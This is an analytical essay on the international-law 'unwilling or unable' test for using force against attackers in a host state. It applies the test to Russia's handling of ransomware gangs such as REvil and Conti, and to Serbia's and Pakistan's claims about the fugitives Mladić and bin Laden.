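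Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer, found that states had invoked the "unwilling or unable" test for years but rarely explained it. Russia used it to justify attacks on Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002. The United States relies on the same test but criticized the bombing, presumably because it disagreed with how Russia applied the test.

Deeks drew on two centuries of state practice to make the test more specific, and grouped the relevant factors under six headings. The victim state should prefer the host state's consent or cooperation to acting alone, and should consider the nature of the threat. It should ask the host to deal with the threat and allow it time to respond. It should reasonably assess the host's control and capacity in the area, and the means the host proposes to use. It should also consider its earlier dealings with the host.

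When a victim state suspects that the host is protecting the attackers, asking the host to act first could alert them. The United States did not tell Pakistan before its 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, and American officials suggested that a warning might have compromised the mission. Skipping the request, even with good reason, deprives the victim of some of the best evidence about the host, because it never learns how the host would have responded.

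Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, extended the test to cyberattacks. In her hypothetical case, someone corrupts the Israeli air force's command system through servers in Turkey, and two jets lose contact and crash into the sea. The code looks like Hezbollah's work. Israel could disable the servers and believes this is the only way to stop the attack. Deeks argues that Israel must still consider whether Turkey is willing and able to stop it.

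Deeks expects the judgment to be harder for cyberattacks than in an ordinary conflict. Attackers can use computers in many countries at once, while armed groups tend to operate from one or a few, so a victim may have to assess many host states. The victim may know which servers are involved without knowing who is behind the attack. Deeks assumes that a host need not stop attacks from merely passing through its public networks, at least in a war between states, but that it must not let attackers use its servers as a base. A victim that damaged a server inside the host's territory would need a legal justification for using force.

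Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, argued in Opinio Juris' *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* that the test is not established law. He was responding to a draft of Deeks's 2012 article, in which she traced the test to the law of neutrality. That law lets a country at war act on neutral soil if the neutral state cannot or will not keep the enemy out. Heller replied that it covers only wars between recognized belligerents and predates the UN Charter's limits on force. He also pointed out that the International Court of Justice had repeatedly required a link between the attackers and a state.

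Heller's other main complaint was about Deeks's examples. She had listed fewer than a dozen, and several had drawn protests, including Colombia's 2008 strike on FARC guerrillas in Ecuador, which the Organization of American States condemned. Heller added cases she had left out, such as Israel's 1985 raid on the PLO's headquarters in Tunis, which was also condemned. He also quoted a footnote in which Deeks said she had found no case where states clearly followed the test out of a sense of legal obligation, which a practice needs to become customary law.

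Readers of the post replied that Heller was asking for the wrong kind of proof. One argued that because the UN Charter already preserves an "inherent" right of self-defense, supporters of the test need state practice only to interpret that existing exception, not to show that custom created a new one. The same reader cited a 2010 report to the United Nations in which Philip Alston, its investigator of unlawful killings, endorsed the test. Heller answered that Alston, like Deeks, had reached this conclusion without properly analyzing what states do and why.

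The debate has since shifted somewhat toward Deeks's position. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, report that at least ten countries openly endorse the test and that others follow it without saying so. But they also find that there is far from a consensus, and some support has proved unreliable. Russia backed away from the test when the United States and its allies used force against the Islamic State group in Syria. France had seemed to favor the test in Syria, but its 2019 statement on cyber operations says that a host state's incapacity or failure to take reasonable measures does not create an exception to the ban on force.

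The test permits a victim state to use force on the same terms whether the host state shelters the attackers or is helpless against them. The victim can therefore avoid the hardest judgment, which is whether the host is unable or unwilling to act, and needs to know only that the host will not stop the attack in time. This also means that an innocent government can have its territory bombed.

Blum and Goldberg object to treating unable and unwilling states alike in every respect. They would base the right to enter a host's territory on necessity instead of self-defense, borrowing a private-law rule that a boat owner in a storm may tie up at a stranger's dock but must pay for any damage. A victim state that acted on an unable host's territory would owe the host compensation for any damage except harm to legitimate targets. This would make victims more careful about striking weak states. But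 it would also give unwilling hosts one more reason to pretend they are unable, because a host that succeeded could claim compensation.

Most ransomware attacks fall well below the threshold for this test. Deeks applies it only to cyberattacks that amount to armed attacks, which she takes to include those with effects similar to conventional military action. Locking a company's files and demanding money ordinarily does not qualify. An attack that shut down hospitals and killed many patients would be more likely to, though lawyers would still argue over it.

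Below that level, it matters again whether the host is unwilling or unable. If due diligence is a binding duty, the victim can take countermeasures against an unwilling host, but not against one that made every reasonable effort. To act on an unable host's territory, the victim would need the host's consent or a plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if nothing else would protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. If the ministry is honest but helpless, the easiest lawful course for the hospitals' government is to get the ministry's written consent for the technicians to enter.

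### Who decides, and on what proof

In practice the state that wants to act judges the host first, and others judge that state afterward, if at all. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both governments have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council can authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can block it. Neither is likely to decide while an attack is under way. The Corfu Channel judgment came two and a half years after the explosions, and the ruling on Zaire's tolerance came more than eight years after Zaire's government had fallen. Even the judges in the Libyan cases took 13 months to decide on Gaddafi. Meanwhile the host makes its own judgment, and Deeks warns that it may respond with force if it considers the victim's attack unlawful.

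A government that acts first should still gather evidence that would persuade outsiders later. Congo v. Uganda shows fairly precisely what kind of evidence can do this. Uganda brought a second claim in that case, about Congolese soldiers who had attacked its embassy in Kinshasa, and won most of it. It had sent Congo a written protest in December 1998, with copies to the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of African Unity. The International Court of Justice took particular note that Congo had not rejected the accusation at the time. The most persuasive evidence for the judges was a report on the embassy buildings that officials of both countries had prepared together on the spot.

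The hospitals' government could do something similar by sending the host the warehouse's address in writing, with a copy to the United Nations, and proposing a joint inspection. Silence or refusal would not prove that the host is protecting the gang, but it would leave a record that the host will have to explain. The government may have far better secret evidence, such as the deputy minister's message telling the police to stay away. If it cannot release the message without exposing its source, other states, much like the judges who read Uganda's intelligence reports, will have only an interested party's word for what the host did.

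## Russia and the ransomware gangs

American investigators have been asking Russia for help with criminal hackers since the mid-1990s, and by 2021 the two countries' presidents were arguing about it in person. Moscow has seldom said that it cannot catch the hackers, and only some of the other reasons it usually gives for leaving them alone amount to a claim of inability.

### What Russia has said

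Russia's most solid reason for not handing over suspects is Article 61 of its constitution, which bars the government from extraditing Russian citizens, according to Bucknell University's *The Constitution of the Russian Federation*. Vladimir Putin relied on this ban in 2018, after American prosecutors charged 13 Russians with interfering in the 2016 presidential election. The Hill's *Putin* reports that he said in an interview that Russia would "never" hand them over and claimed, wrongly, that the United States does not extradite its own citizens either.

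Russia's ban on extraditing its own citizens makes it truly unable to grant a request for their extradition, but does not stop it from trying them itself. Article 12 of the criminal code, in a translation published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, makes citizens liable for crimes they commit abroad against interests that the code protects.

Russian police have also found a way around the ban when they wanted to. In 1994 Vladimir Levin, a system administrator in St. Petersburg, and several accomplices tried to move nearly $11 million out of Citibank accounts. The police seized computers and let the FBI copy one, which held the key evidence. A former agent on the case told Zero Day, for *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, that the Russian police then told the FBI when Levin would be traveling, and British police arrested him at a London airport. An American court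 sentenced him to three years in prison.

Putin has also asked for reciprocity. In an interview in June 2021, days before he met President Biden in Geneva, he said Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States formally agreed to do the same (Reuters, *Putin says Russia would accept conditional handover of cyber criminals to U.S*, 2021). This does not fit Russian law, because the procedural code allows extradition on the basis of reciprocity only for foreigners and stateless people (reproduced in CJAD's *Extradition*). To include its own citizens, Russia would have had to rewrite a chapter of the constitution that parliament has no power to amend. Perhaps Putin meant foreigners hiding in Russia, or perhaps he did not expect Washington to accept. Either way, by offering to hand over cybercriminals on a condition, Russia presented itself as able to do so.

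Another Russian reply is that nobody has made a proper request. "Give us a document, give us an official request," Putin said in the 2018 interview, as RFE/RL quotes him. On July 9, 2021, he told Biden that American security agencies had sent no inquiries about cyberattacks in the past month, according to a Kremlin statement carried by the state news agency TASS. An American official replied that afternoon that the United States had sent several specific requests through official channels, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on President Biden's Call* (2021).

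These statements could both be true. The Kremlin's statement covered one month and one set of agencies, while the American official gave no dates and may have meant requests sent directly by the White House. A few weeks later, the Russian ambassador in Washington said that Russia had fully met ten American requests in 2020 and two in the first half of 2021, while the United States had left 80 Russian requests unanswered. TASS's *Russia's requests regarding cyberattacks remain without reaction from the US* (2021) does not give the number of American requests that Russia turned down, which makes the ambassador's figures for those it met hard to interpret.

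Russia's reply that it received no request would be a good one if true, because a state that has not been asked to act has not shown whether it is able or willing to do so. The reply does not apply to cases in which Russia admits that it was asked.

In the late 1990s, Russia came closest to saying outright that it could not act. The FBI was tracing a series of break-ins at American military and government networks, which it called Moonlight Maze, with help from Russia's interior ministry. According to William Kinane, then the FBI's representative in Moscow, the ministry's work led it to groups that were fronts for the FSB, the security service that succeeded the KGB. A contact at the ministry then invited Kinane for a drink and told him apologetically that the ministry could do nothing more. That was probably true of the ministry, whose police were in no position to investigate the FSB, but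 it was not true of the Russian state.

### The raids of 2010

In 2010 Russia gave the FBI no reason for failing to act against a gang that used a malicious program called Zeus to empty bank accounts. The bureau had spent two years investigating the gang and had counted at least $79 million in thefts. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine's failed cybercrime investigation* describes how American agents persuaded the FSB and the SBU, Ukraine's security service, to plan joint arrests. The main targets were Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian who wrote Zeus, Maksim Yakubets, a Russian who laundered the proceeds, and Vyacheslav Penchukov, who ran a crew in the Ukrainian city of Donetsk. Police in five countries were due to make the arrests on September 29.

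The FBI had been reading the gang's chats since 2009 and sharing them with the SBU and the FSB. In April 2010 another hacker warned Penchukov that the FBI was watching and claimed to have seen the logs. Only a handful of agents knew the logs existed. The Americans suspected a corrupt Ukrainian, and a former SBU officer later said the warning's wording seemed to come straight from a case file. But the FSB had received the same material, so the message alone does not show which service leaked.

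The events in Donetsk point more clearly to the SBU. It postponed its raids for weeks, then reported in early October that its surveillance team had lost Penchukov. When its officers let the FBI's lead agent, Jim Craig, into Penchukov's apartment, it was unnaturally clean and had plainly been empty for days, although the team had recently reported him at home. Police detained five other people that night, but none stayed in custody for long.

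Some Ukrainian officials concluded that the tip had come from Alexander Khodakovsky, who commanded the SBU unit that carried out the raids and joined the Russian-backed separatists in 2014. According to the former officer, Penchukov also used his contacts to have the case moved from Kyiv to the SBU's Donetsk office, which dropped it. A son of Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president at the time, was godfather to Penchukov's daughter.

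The Ukrainian state was divided in this case. Some of its officers had worked with the FBI for more than a year and made arrests, while others warned the man they were supposed to catch. If the obstruction had gone no higher than Khodakovsky, the government could have replaced him and tried again. But the suspect was close to the president's family, so the people who could have overruled the obstructers probably did not want to.

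The FBI had nobody on the ground in Russia. It was waiting to hear that the FSB had raided Yakubets's home, but heard nothing. The Ukrainians tried to reach the Russians, and the FBI kept calling the embassy in Moscow, without success. Some weeks later Russian officers carried out a search in Moscow aimed at Yakubets, but passed on only a fraction of what the Americans had asked for.

That late search is the best evidence in the affair about whether Russia could act. Russian officers could identify Yakubets, obtain a warrant and carry it out, so they probably had the means to do the same on September 29. A slow court or a rival department might explain the delay, but not why the FSB stopped answering the phone.

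Both Russians later appeared to have ties to the state. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT found that, by about 2013, Bogachev's malware was searching infected computers for information about the military and intelligence services of Russia's neighbors and rivals. The U.S. Treasury said in 2019 that Yakubets had been working for the FSB by 2017. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former senior FSB officer, had used his influence to shield the gang after the American charges. None of this proves that the FSB was protecting either man in 2010. It may have recruited them later, after seeing what they could do.

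### REvil

After the Geneva summit, Washington and Moscow set up a working group on cybercrime, run by the two presidents' security councils. The group seemed to have produced results on January 14, 2022, when the FSB announced that it had broken up REvil, a gang that IBM researchers thought had earned more than $120 million in 2020. Krebs on Security (2022) reported 14 arrests and searches at more than two dozen addresses, where officers seized 20 expensive cars and cash worth several million dollars. In Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*, the FSB said it had identified every member of the gang, starting from American information about its leader.

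The arrests proved that Russian police could find a ransomware gang, but they were much weaker evidence that Russia's attitude had changed. At the time, about 100,000 Russian troops were on Ukraine's border, and Biden was threatening severe sanctions if they crossed it. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy", a signal that Russia would keep helping only if the United States held off on sanctions. The American government was still pleased. According to The Record's *White House*, an American official said that the detainees included the person responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the official asked only that Russia prosecute the men in its own courts, so the ban on extradition was no obstacle.

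Russia invaded Ukraine 41 days later, and the working group stopped meeting. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in a newspaper interview carried by TASS that the White House had pulled out in March. The American side said only that the group had not met since the war began. Russian investigators then gave up on charging the men with attacks on Americans and blamed Washington for failing to cooperate, according to SC Media's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles*. When they closed their investigation in early 2023, they had accused eight men of just two remote thefts. That figure comes from a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which the blogger Dissent (2023) published in machine translation in *The FBI tried in vain*.

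The eight men were nevertheless convicted. In October 2024 a court in St. Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. In June 2025 another court sentenced the other four to five years each for payment-card offenses, then released them because they had already served that time awaiting trial. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study by Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence about hackers, says that Russia arrested REvil members in 2023 and that its courts suspended their sentences. Some of that may concern other people, but it does not describe these eight, whose arrests the FSB announced in January 2022 and who spent years in custody.

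The sentences were light compared with the 13 years and seven months that a Texas court gave a Ukrainian REvil affiliate in 2024, but they were for lesser crimes, and three and a half years in a Russian jail is a real punishment. The men do not seem to have had powerful protectors. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports* describes how a defense lawyer asked Khramov to help get the case dropped and his staff declined to interfere. Another lawyer suggested that the defendants could be useful to the special services against Ukrainian hackers, but four of them went to prison.

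The case raises doubts because of who escaped prosecution. The FSB said it had identified the entire gang, but Yevgeniy Polyanin, whom the FBI wanted for REvil attacks, was not among the eight defendants. In 2021 a British newspaper had traced him to a house in Siberia, where he seemed to be living undisturbed.

Moscow's excuse for the narrow charges is partly credible. To prove extortion, a prosecutor normally needs victims who will testify or hand over records, and the victims were in the United States, which had stopped talking to Russia. This is Russia's most substantial claim of inability on ransomware. But the two countries have a treaty on legal assistance, signed in 1999, that does not depend on any working group, and Khramov himself named it as the basis for renewed cooperation in Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*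 (2025). A dated Russian request for victims' evidence under that treaty, and an American refusal, would show that the prosecutors had really tried.

### Cryptex, Trickbot and Conti

Russia kept arresting some cybercriminals during the war. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the servers and funds of Cryptex and two related services, which they accused of laundering money for ransomware gangs and other criminals. The United States also imposed sanctions on Cryptex and on Sergey Ivanov, the Russian who ran the services. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles major criminal cases, said it had opened its own investigation, detained nearly 100 people, and seized about $16 million in rubles, along with vehicles and property. In December 2024 Ivanov was still in custody awaiting trial.

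Recorded Future argues that nobody could have prepared so many arrests in several regions within a week, so the Russians must already have been watching Cryptex and acted only when foreign pressure made inaction embarrassing. The claim that they were already watching is convincing, but the claim about foreign pressure is less so, because investigators who had been building a case for months might have rushed to make arrests once the American seizures alerted the suspects. Either way, Russian police could find and detain a large criminal network that did most of its business abroad.

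The Trickbot and Conti gangs are closely linked, and Trickbot's members developed the Conti ransomware. During Operation Endgame, a European-led campaign against ransomware that began in May 2024, German police named several Trickbot members and had them placed on the European Union's most-wanted list. They identified one, Vitalii Kovalev, as the leader of Conti. As of September 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against Kovalev or three of the others. Russian media reported the arrest of a fifth man, Fyodor Andreev, in July 2024, two months after the German police named him.

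He may have been arrested without the news reaching anyone abroad. Recorded Future found signs in leaked chats of detentions that never reached the press, including that of a Conti member who said in September 2024 that he had just been released. Still, a government that publishes photographs of seized banknotes in one case has an obvious reason to publicize the capture of a man on Europe's most-wanted list, if it means to keep him in custody.

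Recorded Future prefers the explanation that Conti's leaders are useful to the Russian state. In leaked messages, a senior member who called himself Professor discussed giving a list to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and mentioned contacts in the foreign intelligence service who wanted material on COVID-19. Other chats suggest that the gang targeted Bellingcat, a group of online investigators who have exposed Russian agents, on behalf of the FSB. A researcher has also linked the gang to a member of Russia's parliament, who allegedly shared private flights to Dubai with some of the gang's members.

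Whoever wrote these messages may have been boasting or may have got details wrong. Recorded Future cites a hacker's claim that "Bentley", Trickbot's leader, was linked to the FSB, and takes Bentley to be Kovalev. But its list of wanted men gives Bentley as an alias of both Kovalev and another Trickbot member, Maksim Galochkin, so the claim may be about Galochkin instead.

When the U.S. Treasury sanctioned seven Trickbot members in February 2023, it said that current members of the group were associated with Russian intelligence services. But this was a year after the Conti and Trickbot chats leaked, and the Treasury did not publish its evidence. If officials relied on the same chats, their statement adds little independent support to the company's study. No court has tested the claim that the Russian state protects Conti.

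*Dark Covenant 3.0* is the third in a series that began in 2021. The series describes three kinds of link between hackers and the Russian state: direct association, indirect affiliation and tacit agreement. It argues that Russia manages its criminals, sheltering those who provide intelligence and giving up those who only handle money. A weakness of this theory is that almost any evidence can be made to fit it. The company takes the lack of arrests as a sign of protection, and describes the arrests that do happen as choreographed or as "reputational triage".

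The narrower claim, that being useful to the state keeps criminals safe, is easier to check, but the evidence is mixed. Kovalev and Cryptex fit the claim, while Aeza, a Russian internet hosting company, fits less well. Aeza had hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, which should have made it useful, but in April 2025 police arrested its chief executive and a co-founder over an online drug market on its servers. Recorded Future argues that selling drugs to Russians crossed a political line. This is plausible, and it suggests that who the victims are may matter more than any service to the state.

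### Whom the gangs attack

Russian-speaking ransomware gangs seem to believe they are safe as long as they leave Russians alone. They commonly forbid their affiliates, the freelance hackers who carry out attacks for a share of the ransom, to attack victims in Russia or in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Russian hackers already held this belief in the early 2000s.

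This is useful evidence because the people who follow the rule have their own liberty at stake. They would have little reason to give up a large nearby market if they thought Russian police could not find them. Weak policing might partly explain the rule, since even weak forces do better when victims live nearby and complain in person. But the rule is unlikely to have lasted 20 years if breaking it carried no danger.

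Recorded Future reports that the operators have more recently also put the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil as well as Russia, off limits. But the same study counts 100 Indian victims on the gangs' websites in 2024, more than in any other Asian country, so many gangs either have no such rule or do not enforce it. If they did obey it, that would suggest that they follow Russia's foreign policy and not just its criminal law.

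*Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (2023), by Karen Nershi and Shelby Grossman, is a better attempt to detect politics in the choice of victims. Nershi and Grossman collected records of more than 4,000 victims in 102 countries from the websites where gangs publish stolen data, covering May 2019 to May 2022. They separated the gangs that appeared to be based in Russia from those based elsewhere, and compared how often each group attacked organizations in six democracies as national elections approached. Attacks by the Russia-based gangs rose from about four months before an election, while attacks by the other gangs showed no similar rise.

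The comparison with other gangs is the study's best feature. If ransomware simply paid better during election campaigns because public bodies were nervous, gangs everywhere should have attacked more often then. But the three years of data include only a few elections in six countries, and one busy autumn in the United States could account for much of the pattern. The count is also partial, because the websites mostly show victims who did not pay quickly. Patriotic hackers could also time their attacks to elections without orders from anyone.

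Nershi and Grossman conclude that the gangs have loose ties to the Russian government and are independent businesses that occasionally do it a favor and, in return, are not prosecuted. If that is right, Russia has some influence over the gangs but does not run them. It could probably get them to avoid foreign hospitals, even if it could not put them all in prison.

### Four explanations

Little in this record suggests that Russia lacks the means to arrest ransomware criminals it can identify. It is still unclear why Russia so often does not arrest them. The state may protect the gangs, officials may take bribes from them, agencies may obstruct one another, or Moscow may have refused to help the West since the war began.

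Of the possible explanations for Russia's conduct, the war in Ukraine explains the least. It can account for the collapse of the REvil charges, and Russia can be expected to give little help to governments that arm Ukraine. But the FSB stopped responding in 2010, when relations were fairly good, and the Cryptex arrests came in the third year of the fighting. Refusing to cooperate with an enemy is understandable, but it is still a form of unwillingness.

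Bribery has the best documentation because a Russian court has examined a case. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes a security officer who went to prison for taking bribes from hackers. DFRLab interprets the arguments in his defense as evidence that such payments had become normal, a kind of tax that criminals pay to be left alone. Users of hacker forums say much the same. One supposed that the developers of a popular data-stealing program were safe in Russia as long as they gave the authorities a cut. DFRLab warns against taking the officer's conviction as the start of a crackdown on cybercrime. But the conviction does show that the leadership can remove a bribed officer when it wants to, which makes it harder to blame corruption for everything the leadership leaves alone.

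Several episodes are consistent with rivalry between Russian agencies. The interior ministry clashed with the FSB in Moonlight Maze, and the Investigative Committee, not the FSB, arrested the Cryptex suspects. Some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or friendly toward ransomware while the police were on the Americans' side. The REvil case does not fit this pattern, because the FSB made the arrests.

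Russian officers who want to help foreign investigators also have reason to be afraid. Sergei Mikhailov, a deputy head of the FSB's cybercrime center, gave an American postal investigator the database of CarderPlanet, a large market for stolen bank cards. In December 2016 Russia arrested him and Ruslan Stoyanov of the security firm Kaspersky Lab for allegedly passing secrets to the FBI in another case, and a court later sentenced Mikhailov to 22 years for treason. The charge was that the two had offered to sell the FBI a company's database for $10 million, and a businessman whom Mikhailov had helped convict had reportedly sworn revenge, so Russia may not have been punishing him for helping foreigners. The case still discouraged cooperation. Fortune (2017) reported that one Western expert's friend at a Russian security firm had stopped discussing cybercrime with him. A Russian policeman who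 now says he can do nothing may be telling the truth about himself, but his own government has made him unable to act.

State protection is the best explanation for Yakubets and probably for Kovalev, but a poor one for the REvil defendants and Cryptex. Most likely, the leadership routinely tolerates attacks on foreigners, intelligence officers shelter the hackers they find useful, and lower officials collect money from the rest.

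The mixture matters less to a requesting state because Russia's leadership can apparently overrule whoever is in the way. In January 2022, when the leadership had something to gain from Washington, Russia arrested 14 people. Russia is therefore able to arrest named ransomware suspects but mostly unwilling to. It is truly unable to extradite its citizens, and it may have been unable to prove some of the ransomware charges without American witnesses.

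"Feigned inability" therefore poorly describes most of what Russia does. Russia has cited its constitution, problems with paperwork and the other side's behavior far more often than a lack of means. The pretense lies mainly in using a real ban on extradition to avoid the question of a trial at home, which the ban does not prevent.

### Arrests outside Russia

American investigators long ago stopped relying on Moscow to change its mind, and instead wait for suspects to travel. In 2014, police in the Maldives arrested Roman Seleznev, a card thief and the son of a Russian member of parliament, at an airport and handed him to the United States. Russia called it a kidnapping. Swiss police caught Penchukov in 2022, twelve years after he evaded capture in Donetsk, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

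Russia's efforts to get such people back are also evidence of whether it is willing to prosecute them. Its interior ministry opened a case against Alexander Vinnik to stop his extradition to the United States. He later admitted in an American court to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. When he returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in February 2025, Russia dropped its case and freed him, according to Recorded Future. Exchanges involve promises that outsiders do not see, and Washington had agreed to let him go. But because Russia dropped the case once he was home, it looks like the prosecution was meant to rescue him. Seleznev had returned in another exchange six months earlier.

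The arrests abroad continued in 2026. In July, Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* reported that Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee, had been arrested in Thailand and faces up to ten years in an American prison. It added that such arrests of Russian hackers have become fairly rare. Still, by September the United States had extradited three Russians accused of cybercrime since June, from Cyprus, Georgia and Thailand (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026)).

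This route doesn't require governments to judge Russia, but it is slow and depends on where suspects travel. Searzhudin Aktulayev, one of the three, is accused of sending malicious files to about 80,000 users of a website for freelance workers in 2016 and 2017. Cyprus arrested him in May 2025 and handed him over 15 months later.

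## Three claims tested by later events in Serbia, Pakistan and Cambodia

Outsiders still know little about why Russia left particular hackers alone, because its security services keep their files closed. Later events have tested the claims of three other host governments more fully. Serbia said for years that it could not find a wanted general, but eventually found him. Pakistan said it did not know where Osama bin Laden was, and American commandos later killed him in one of its garrison towns. Cambodia described its online scam compounds as hard to suppress, then raided more than a hundred sites within months.

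### Serbia and the missing general

In July 1995 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague, indicted Ratko Mladić and Radovan Karadžić, the military and political leaders of the Bosnian Serbs. It later charged them with genocide for the massacre of some 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Mladić lived fairly openly in Serbia's capital, Belgrade, until President Slobodan Milošević fell from power in 2000. Mladić then disappeared from public view, and successive Serbian governments said they did not know where he was.

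The tribunal had no police and relied on states to make arrests. Its prosecutor reported regularly to the UN Security Council on how well those states cooperated. Requesting states seldom have an outside assessor who makes repeated, specific requests of the host state and records what it provides. The prosecutor was not neutral, because she or he wanted suspects brought to trial, but the host state could respond publicly to each report.

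Serge Brammertz, who became prosecutor in 2008, told the Council in his first address that all four remaining fugitives, including Mladić and Karadžić, were "within reach of the authorities in Serbia", according to Jennings, a reporter in The Hague. He was right about the country, because Serbian officers eventually arrested all four there. But the arrests do not prove that the authorities knew where the men were in 2008.

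His other complaint, about access to documents, was better evidence of unwillingness, because a government that cannot find a man in hiding can still open its own archives. IWPR's *Brammertz Slams Serbian Tribunal Cooperation* reports that his office was struggling to get important documents from Belgrade and faced "significant obstacles" in reaching vital archives. Serbia may have had a separate reason to withhold the records, though, since Bosnia had been suing it for genocide in another court and the wartime records could have helped Bosnia's case.

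On July 21, 2008, Serbian officers arrested Karadžić in Belgrade. He had grown a long beard and had practiced alternative medicine and given public lectures under a false name. A new government that wanted to join the European Union had taken office two weeks earlier and had just replaced the head of the civilian intelligence service. Two weeks is too short to build a tracking team from nothing, so the service probably had the lead, or the means to find one, before the change.

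Karadžić's arrest is strong but not conclusive evidence that Serbia had previously lacked only the will to capture him. Police had arrested Stojan Župljanin, another of the four fugitives, in June under the outgoing government, so that government was not protecting all of them. The search for Karadžić might also have happened to produce a useful lead that July. VOA reported that by December Brammertz saw a significant improvement in Serbia's cooperation and singled out the two arrests.

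If a lack of will had been the only obstacle, Mladić's arrest should have followed quickly. It took almost three more years, and the prosecutor's complaints changed during that time. In June 2010, according to the ICTY, Brammertz told the Council that Serbia was giving adequate access to documents, archives and witnesses, and stressed the importance of Mladić diaries that the authorities had recently seized. But the search had produced "few tangible results", and he wanted Serbia to review its methods. He was sharper that December, when only two of the 161 people the tribunal had indicted were still free. According to UN News' *State cooperation vital to completing work of UN war tribunals* (2010), he said Serbia had to close the gap between its stated commitment and "the effectiveness of its operations on the ground".

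When the archives were blocked, the government seemed not to want to help. When they were open but the search was poor, it seemed mostly willing to help, but its searchers seemed incompetent or disloyal. The diaries were evidence against Mladić, so it is hard to explain why the leadership would hand them over if it was still protecting him. It could have done so to buy time, but that would have been a large concession.

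The European Union tied rewards for Serbia to the prosecutor's findings. In 2006 it broke off talks on an association agreement because Serbia had not handed over Mladić. It resumed them in 2007 and signed the agreement the next year, but held back its main benefits. In June 2010, according to Global Policy Forum, Brammertz briefed EU ministers shortly before they agreed to start ratifying the agreement. While Mladić was still free, Rettman of the news site EUobserver obtained a draft report in which the prosecutor found that Serbia's efforts "have not been sufficient". That finding threatened Serbia's hopes of becoming a candidate for membership that year.

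Serbian officers arrested Mladić on May 26, 2011, in a cousin's house in a village north of Belgrade. The EU's foreign policy chief was visiting Belgrade that day, and many people suspected that Serbia had known where he was and waited for the best moment to arrest him. Brammertz, the ICTY prosecutor, instead credited "operational improvements" in the text of his June address. Brammertz (2011) later praised Serbia's National Security Council, the team that had tracked the fugitives and the officers who made the arrests. If he was right, European pressure made Serbia search better rather than give up a man it already had. Serbian officers caught Goran Hadžić, the last fugitive, less than eight weeks after Mladić, which fits either account.

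Serbian officials have since acknowledged that the army sheltered Mladić on its premises until mid-2002. Former comrades then moved him between apartments in Belgrade until about 2006, and after that he depended on relatives. Serbia claimed not to know where he was. Until 2002 this was false, at least for the army. In the next few years some officials probably knew and others did not, as in a divided state. After 2008 the claim may have been mostly true of the leadership, though he was hiding in a cousin's house, an obvious place to look.

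One sign of this protection was visible in July 2004, when tribunal investigators watching Hadžić's house photographed him leaving with a bag, hours after prosecutors had sent his sealed indictment to Belgrade. Few people could have known about the indictment, so someone inside the state almost certainly warned him. The photographs did not show how senior the informant was, and they concerned Hadžić, not Mladić.

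After Mladić's arrest, Serbia's representative told the Security Council that the country had arrested and transferred 45 of the 46 suspects believed to be there, according to a United Nations press release. This appeared to be a strong defense, but many of those suspects had surrendered, some after the government encouraged them with help for their families. The record therefore does not necessarily show that the government was good at finding a suspect who refused to surrender.

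Mladić's arrest did not settle the question of who in the state had helped him. JURIST's *ICTY prosecutor says Mladic arrest good step but took too long* (2011) reports that Brammertz asked why the arrest had taken nearly 16 years. The ICTY noted that Serbia had promised to investigate and prosecute the networks that had supported him. In December, with both men in custody, Brammertz was still waiting for the results.

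### Pakistan and the house in Abbottabad

Pakistan claimed ignorance more often than weakness. In December 2009 Prime Minister Yousuf Raza Gilani said he did not think bin Laden was in his country. Two months earlier Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, had told Pakistani journalists that she found it hard to believe nobody in their government knew where al-Qaeda's leaders were. In public, she based her suspicion on how long the group had operated in Pakistan, not on evidence about any particular official.

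On May 2, 2011, American commandos killed bin Laden in a house in Abbottabad. ABC News' *Leaked Osama Bin Laden Report Accuses Pakistani Officials of 'Gross Incompetence'* (2013) notes that he had been in Pakistan for nine years and had spent six of them in that compound, less than a mile from a military academy. Gilani had been wrong about where bin Laden was, but that did not establish whether anyone in authority had known the truth.

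Pakistan set up the Abbottabad Commission to establish whether incompetence or complicity lay behind the failure, and gave it broad investigative powers, according to Al Jazeera's *Leaked report shows Bin Laden's 'hidden life'* (2013). The commission finished its work in 2012 and gave the prime minister its report at the start of 2013 (The Century Foundation's *Killing bin Laden*). The government did not publish the report, but Al Jazeera obtained a copy and released it that July.

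The commission found "culpable negligence" at almost every level of government and blamed the army, the intelligence services, the police and the civilian administration. It coined the term "Governance Implosion Syndrome" for this condition. It reached no verdict on complicity, writing that at some undetermined level "a grave complicity may or may not have been involved" (quoted in Al Jazeera's *Bin Laden raid reveals 'state failure'*). Los Angeles Times' *Leaked Pakistan report faults government for failing to find Bin Laden* (2013) reports that the commission did not have enough evidence to assert that the government was complicit.

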